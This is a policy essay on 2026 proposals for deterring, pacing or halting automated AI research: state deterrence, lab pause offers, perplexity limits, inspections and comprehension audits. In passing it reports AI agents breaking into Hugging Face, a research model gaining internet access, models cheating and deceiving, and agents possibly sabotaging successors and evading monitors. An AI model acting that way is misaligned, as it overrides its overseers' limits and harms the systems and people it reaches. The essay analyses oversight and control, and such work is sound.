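War may be less likely than either side of this argument suggests. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.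 Better monitoring would therefore prevent some mistaken attacks but make an attack more likely when the danger was real.

### Reassurance instead of threats

Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly, through many small advances, so that no single moment gives one side complete dominance. In the meantime, he thinks the United States should keep up in AI, gather better intelligence, and protect and disperse its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry and doesn't try to limit the pace of progress. MAIM requires data centres to remain vulnerable, so a country can't fully follow both MAIM and the advice to make its AI industry more resilient.

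Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for assuming that no such promise could be believed. A rival need not be completely reassured, because it is also unsure whether AI could make anyone dominant and whether the United States would achieve that dominance. Suppose a Chinese leader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI could make a country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would then become dominant, and a 50% chance that it would use its dominance to destroy the Chinese government. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If American promises reduce the last figure to 20%, the overall chance falls to 5%, which might be too low to justify a war.

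Patell and Guest acknowledge that a promise like this is hard to keep credible. A penalty that seems enormous today might mean little to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and a future government might not feel bound by it. They suggest making some promises harder to break, such as by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that an AI system follows. Even if that worked, it would address only the fear of domination. A country that completely trusted American intentions would still be in danger if the Americans lost control of their AI, so reassurance can't replace a limit on automated research.

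### What governments and their advisers have said in 2026

Neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have announced that it would sabotage a rival's automated AI research. Early in the year, Mazarr judged that neither government saw itself approaching a decisive disadvantage. Since then, leaders in both countries have treated foreign AI more openly as a security problem. In September, Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall et al.). The same month, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky 2026, *We're all going to die?*). Both statements make the fears that MAIM relies on seem less hypothetical, though neither threatens an attack.

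*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States should, in some circumstances, consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system is finished. Officials would have to choose the targets and weigh the risk of a general war. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that many critics called the idea reckless. The proposal also uses AGI as its threshold, which Hendrycks and Khoja had rejected as too vague. A Chinese company could not easily tell which of its models would count as AGI, so it would not know what to avoid.

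In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. A year earlier, Wildeford and Delaney had written that people saw missile attacks on data centres as unacceptable. The bombing weakens that taboo, but it is weak evidence about whether a country would start a war over AI research, because Iran was already at war and the countries it hit had no nuclear weapons.

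### Threats compared with an agreement

A rule against fully automated research would work differently if the two countries agreed on it than if each enforced it by threatening the other. In this table, the agreement includes inspections.

| Question | Enforced by threats | Enforced by agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether a country has crossed the line? | Its rival | Inspectors or a joint body that both sides accept |
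| What counts as proof? | Whatever convinces the rival's leaders, often from spies | Evidence that both sides have agreed to accept |
| What happens after a false alarm? | Possibly a damaged data centre, followed by retaliation | An inspection, perhaps with a temporary stop |
| When can it start? | As soon as one country can make a credible threat | After negotiations, which could take years |

Under a system of threats, each country would have to judge whether a competitor had fully automated its AI research. China would gain by slowing American AI even if no such automation were under way, and the United States would likewise gain by slowing Chinese AI. The accused country might therefore assume that its rival had invented the accusation. Even an honest accuser might fail to persuade anyone, because spies can't easily show their evidence without revealing how they got it.

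Mistaken suspicions would do less harm under an agreement with inspections than under a threat of attack. A laboratory that inspectors wrongly suspect might lose a few weeks of work and some of its secrets, whereas a mistaken attack could destroy a data centre and kill people. This difference matters most when the evidence is poor, as it probably would be for full automation. However, a country under an agreement can delay inspectors while its research continues.

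States could also back an agreement with force. According to MIRI's analysis, MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international ban on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, wants countries to declare publicly that they will punish anyone who breaks an AI agreement, with a penalty greater than the violator's gain. But a country that had gained superintelligence by cheating might be too powerful to punish. Manheim also hopes the declaration would show a future superintelligence how to remedy the violation, which would work only if the system cared about doing so.

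Hendrycks and Khoja expect threats to lead to agreements, because governments won't accept inspections without a strong reason and mutual vulnerability would give them one. Mazarr thinks threats would encourage secrecy instead. Both could be right about different countries. A government close to fully automating AI research would benefit from hiding it, but other governments would benefit from proving that they weren't close. To prove it, they would have to show inspectors where their most important data centres were and what the centres were being used for, which would give a rival a better list of targets if the talks later failed.

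## How could a halt be agreed, checked and lifted?

A company that crosses the threshold for automated research has more to gain from continuing than it did before, because each month of faster research could add several months to its lead. Its competitors know this, so they would find it hard to trust its promise to stop. An agreement has to give every company a good reason to halt and a way to check whether the others have halted too.

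### Why each company would rather continue

Suppose two companies are close to full automation and each must decide whether to halt. In the table below, the first number in each cell is how good the result is for company A, and the second is how good it is for company B. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

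If B halts, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by halting. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by halting. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both halted.

Inspections can change this. Suppose that inspectors catch a company that breaks the agreement with probability q, and that the other company then resumes too, which leaves both with 1. On average, cheating is worth:

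4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q

The expected payoff from cheating is less than the 3 from halting if inspectors catch more than one-third of cheats. If automated research raises the payoff from continuing alone to 10, they have to catch more than 78%. Inspections therefore have to improve as AI gets closer to doing research by itself.

The calculation is different for a company that fears its own AI. If A thinks that racing ahead could end in losing control, it might value racing ahead at 2 instead of 4. It would then rather halt if B halts too, so it would have no reason to cheat. It still wouldn't want to halt alone, so it would need to know what B is doing. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put themselves in this position when they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared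 Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. If the leaders of every company sincerely hold this view, the main obstacle to a halt is that they can't check on each other.

### What companies and their employees have offered

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic thinks a halt would be harder to check than a limit on missiles, because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. The United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic notes that such arrangements took decades to build.

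The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until someone has built the systems for checking, and "we expect that we would" is a prediction, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also had a lot to lose by stopping. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), it had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially at the start of June to sell shares to the public.

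The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not call for a stop or a pause. The signatories include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's two most senior scientists, Meta's chief AI scientist, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

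The signatories' published comments show that they agree on little else. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI want to be able to slow it down, but it doesn't show when they would want to do so.

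Amodei was more specific in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps, which could happen in any order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Anthropic has committed to this alone and wants governments to require it of the others.
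- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

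He also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how dangerous ones behave. Today's models can cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these problems directly, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues argue the opposite, that a halt should come before AI can do research. Both arguments have some force, because more capable models are more useful for safety research but also make a halt harder to enforce.

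### A limit on how well models predict text

In November, OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Downes (2026) in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew. Downes considers this a fancy way of proposing no limits at all. That criticism would be fair if each company decided for itself when it was confident enough.

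The proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pre-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by it. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

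OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone".

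A limit on perplexity avoids one weakness of a cap on computing, which permits more capable models as training methods improve. A company that makes its training three times as efficient would reach the same perplexity with a third of the computing, but would still have to stop there. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computing as the measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from greater efficiency.

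But the company could then spend the computing it saved on reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't measure. This is the main objection in Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and offers to work on shared measures, but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks in detail.

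OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of an extremely capable model that doesn't use the letter Z, and so would do badly at predicting ordinary text.

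Kaplan's third objection is that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would put more effort into the improvements it still allowed.

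Companies also can't yet compare their results, because each tests on its own private code. A shared test would solve this, but only if no company trained on it. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the limit would be worth having, but other pacing proposals are better. Kaplan would add measures of how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last measure would make the proposal similar to a trigger based on research automation.

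### Moving resources away from risky research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, responded to the July letter with a plan to redirect research. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving existing models to more customers, developing applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences.

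This would make a halt cheaper for companies. In the earlier example, where continuing alone was worth 10 and a joint halt was worth 3, inspectors had to catch 78% of cheats. If earnings from existing models raised the value of a joint halt to 5, inspectors would need to catch only 56%. However, the plan would make cheating harder to detect, because the company's data centres would still be running at full capacity.

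IFP does not think automated research justifies such a response yet. Most of its 23 recommendations concern preparation. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI, to draft the thresholds and the plan for moving resources. CAISI would get a budget of at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside AI companies. IFP also wants the United States to use its talks with China to develop common guidelines and discuss which verification methods each side would accept.

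### What inspectors would have to check

Inspectors enforcing an ordinary limit on training would mainly look for large training runs. To check this trigger, they would also need to find out how a company divides its computing power between research and other uses, how much of the research is directed by AI, and whether staff still understand that research.

IFP describes several tools for checking how companies use computing power. Meters in a data centre could record power use and other signals that indicate what kind of work the chips are doing. Secure features in the chips could confirm how a company is using the chips. Inspectors could rerun a small sample of jobs to see whether the results match what the company declared. A trusted AI system could examine secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory erased. None of these tools is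 mature, and even by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

Automated research is especially hard to detect with power meters. A meter might distinguish a training run from a model answering questions, but that would not separate an AI agent planning an experiment from one planning a customer's holiday, since both are answering questions. Suppose a company declares that 60,000 of its chips serve customers and 5,000 run its research agents. If it secretly moves 15,000 chips from customers to research, it has four times as many automated researchers as it declared, while its power use hardly changes. Inspectors might detect the move by comparing the declared figures with customers' bills, but they would need access to the company's accounts as well as its meters.

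Without better tools, governments could still check a complete shutdown, because idle data centres use much less power. IFP therefore warns that pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". All these methods work only in data centres that inspectors know about, so intelligence agencies would have to search for others.

IFP suggests measuring how much of the research AI directs by comparing the computing used for AI-designed experiments with that used for human-designed ones. Companies would also report how often people review or correct each type of task. These figures would be useful, but a company could count an AI's proposal as human-designed because a researcher had put their name to it. Inspectors would have to speak to the researcher to detect this.

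### Evaluators inside companies and reports to governments

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to an AI company. They can examine unreleased models, research records and training processes, and ask staff about them. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements of defined scope for METR and three other organisations.

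Embedded evaluators could help competing companies trust each other during a halt. If METR worked inside two competitors, it could tell each that the other had stopped without revealing secrets. But it could not vouch for a company that had not let it in, which for now includes every Chinese developer. AI companies admit evaluators by agreement and can dismiss them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR's experience at Anthropic also showed how much of the important evidence a company can keep out of a public report.

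Confidential reports to a government need less redaction than public ones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, developers would regularly send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, specifically covers internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can greatly accelerate AI research. IFP supports these reporting rules and notes that the laws in California and New York would not have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

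Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combines the two approaches. It would require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Confidential reports alone would do little for an agreement between rivals, who could not read them. A Chinese company, for example, would be unlikely to stop its research just because the American government had privately concluded that OpenAI had stopped. A summary would also contain the company's own account of its research, which a government without inspectors could not check.

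### Testing whether people understand the research

None of these reports directly measures whether a company's researchers understand what their AI is doing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors test this by questioning the researchers. The auditors would choose an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to the training recipe, and study its records. They would then call in the people responsible at short notice for something like an oral exam, lasting perhaps ninety minutes.

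The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one researcher would have to understand the design, what the code does and why the team made its main choices. The researchers would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field fully can.

If the team failed, it would have to stop developing that piece of work, and the company could not release anything that depended on it until the auditors confirmed that the team understood it. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything. A team could appeal to a review board, but the restrictions would stay in place during the appeal. The work would also go on hold if the team did not turn up in time, so a company would gain nothing by stalling.

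Auditors could not question people about every piece of work, so they would choose a random sample. The table shows how large the sample would need to be to include at least one piece that nobody understands.

| Share of the work that nobody understands | Audits for a 90% chance of finding a case | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter would thus almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but they could easily miss a single dangerous case. If a company completed 200 pieces of work in the quarter, 17 random audits would have less than a 9% chance of including any particular one. Auditors would therefore choose some cases that looked risky, such as those people had spent little time reviewing.

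Some evidence suggests that people are reviewing code less closely. Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code written with AI, and to 46% for other code. If reviewers had made the same number of comments on three times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about a third. So reviewers may be working as hard as before but have too much to read. Practices inside frontier companies may differ, but Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

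Unlike tests of speed, these audits would detect a loss of understanding directly. A company could respond by slowing its AI agents until its staff could keep up. But no company has tried the audits yet, and the grading would need refinement. Researchers might cram before the meeting, and a company could hide projects from the auditors. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income might also hesitate to fail it. A team that passed could still have built a dangerous model, because its members could understand how they made it without knowing what it would do.

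### A company can stop

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can halt its most valuable work. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", the Rupture Brief reports. OpenAI can now cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so technical ability is not the main obstacle to stopping.

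OpenAI's pause is weak evidence that companies would stop because of automated research. It lasted eleven days, and OpenAI alone decided when to begin and end it. The company also had a fault it could repair, and its frontier training now runs without live internet access. If AI took over most of the research, there might be no fault to repair, because the AI would be doing what the company had built it to do. A halt might then have to last for months or years while people worked out how to keep control.

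### Who should judge, and what should end a halt?

Under Anthropic's standard, a credible pause needs a trigger, a judge and a condition for lifting it. Most of the 2026 proposals lack at least one of these.

| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
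| Amodei, September | None; each model gets enough time for safety work | Outside evaluators | Evaluators confirm that the work is adequate |
| Pachocki, November | A shared limit on perplexity and other measures | No outside judge named | Monitoring reaches a concrete milestone |
| IFP | Risk thresholds for automated research | Government, advised by CAISI | Not specified |
| Comprehension audits | Staff can't explain their work | Independent auditors, with a right of appeal | Auditors confirm that staff now understand it |

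A company that judges itself has a conflict of interest. Independent evaluators know more about AI than most governments do, but they have no power to make a company stop. IFP argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to move resources across an industry. An American agency would be unlikely to satisfy China. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that even a group of democracies would be too narrow. The paper recommends a body linked to the United Nations that could certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would have a central role in setting the body's standards.

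Such a body would be more widely acceptable but probably slow, while AI time horizons are doubling about every four months. Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on the threshold and the response beforehand, so that technical inspectors would only have to decide whether a company had crossed the threshold. The rule could also require a temporary stop whenever a company withheld the evidence, much as the comprehension audits do.

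The condition for lifting a halt should match the reason for starting it. If the worry is that people no longer understand the research, the company's staff could show that they do by passing independent audits. If it is that AI agents might sabotage their successors, the company could show that its monitors catch them. To test a monitor, inspectors might have agents attempt sabotage in ways the company didn't know about beforehand. A monitor that misses 1% of attempts has only about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row, so if a monitor caught all 300, inspectors could be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar attempts. They would know less about attempts by a more capable model, which might use methods the testers hadn't thought of.

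Pachocki's "concrete milestone" could be a test of this kind, but someone would have to specify it before the halt began. Otherwise companies would argue for an easy test once they were losing money, and their critics would argue for one that nobody could pass. The halt would also have to allow some experiments on advanced models, because without them nobody could gather evidence that monitoring had improved.

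A fixed end date would be simpler and would reassure governments that fear a permanent ban. But the halt would then end even if nothing had become safer, and companies could spend it preparing to race. Governments could instead let the halt lapse every six months unless they renewed it. This would make an endless halt less likely, but one reluctant government could end the halt by refusing to renew it. Lifting the limits in steps, as OpenAI's leaders propose, would reduce the risk of a sudden jump in capability at the end.

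### Objections and replies

The most common objection to a halt is that less careful developers would catch up. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about eight months behind American ones. If American companies alone stopped for a year and Chinese companies continued at the same pace, they would end up about four months ahead. This is a good argument against a long halt by one country, and Anthropic makes the same point about a halt by one company.

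The real gap might close more slowly, because Chinese developers partly learn from the outputs of American models. IFP cites an industry estimate that preventing this would add about seven months to the American lead, and thinks that stricter chip controls and other measures could extend the lead to more than two years. American companies could then slow down for longer without losing their lead. But if the United States offered a joint halt while tightening its chip controls, China might see the offer as an attempt to keep it permanently behind.

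A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm from a slowdown depends on how fast AI would otherwise have moved. Suppose a cure is six years away at today's pace. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the cure would arrive in about seven months, and if governments held the speed-up to three times, it would take two years. Some patients would die in the extra 17 months, but the cure would still come four years earlier than at today's pace. IFP makes a similar argument, and adds that companies could use the computing power they diverted from research to spread the benefits of existing models. A complete halt would be harder to defend this way, particularly if it lasted for years. Much medical research also depends on clinical trials, which faster AI research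 can't speed up nearly as much.

Others worry that a halt would protect the leading companies, but this depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 158 on some index and its competitors' models score 150 and 145. If everyone stops training, the leader keeps its advantage. If everyone may train up to a score of 160, the competitors can catch up. The leader would therefore prefer a freeze and the others a common limit, which could make either hard to agree on. An agreement among companies to hold back their products could also resemble a cartel, so governments would have to authorise and supervise it. One of IFP's criteria is that new rules should not concentrate power in a few companies.

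These objections compare a planned halt with no halt, but governments may also act without a plan. IFP points out that fourteen American states are considering bans on new data centres and that New York has already paused permits for the largest ones. A serious AI accident would strengthen demands for such bans. A ban on new data centres would make AI scarcer for hospitals and businesses, but a company could continue its automated research in the data centres it already had.
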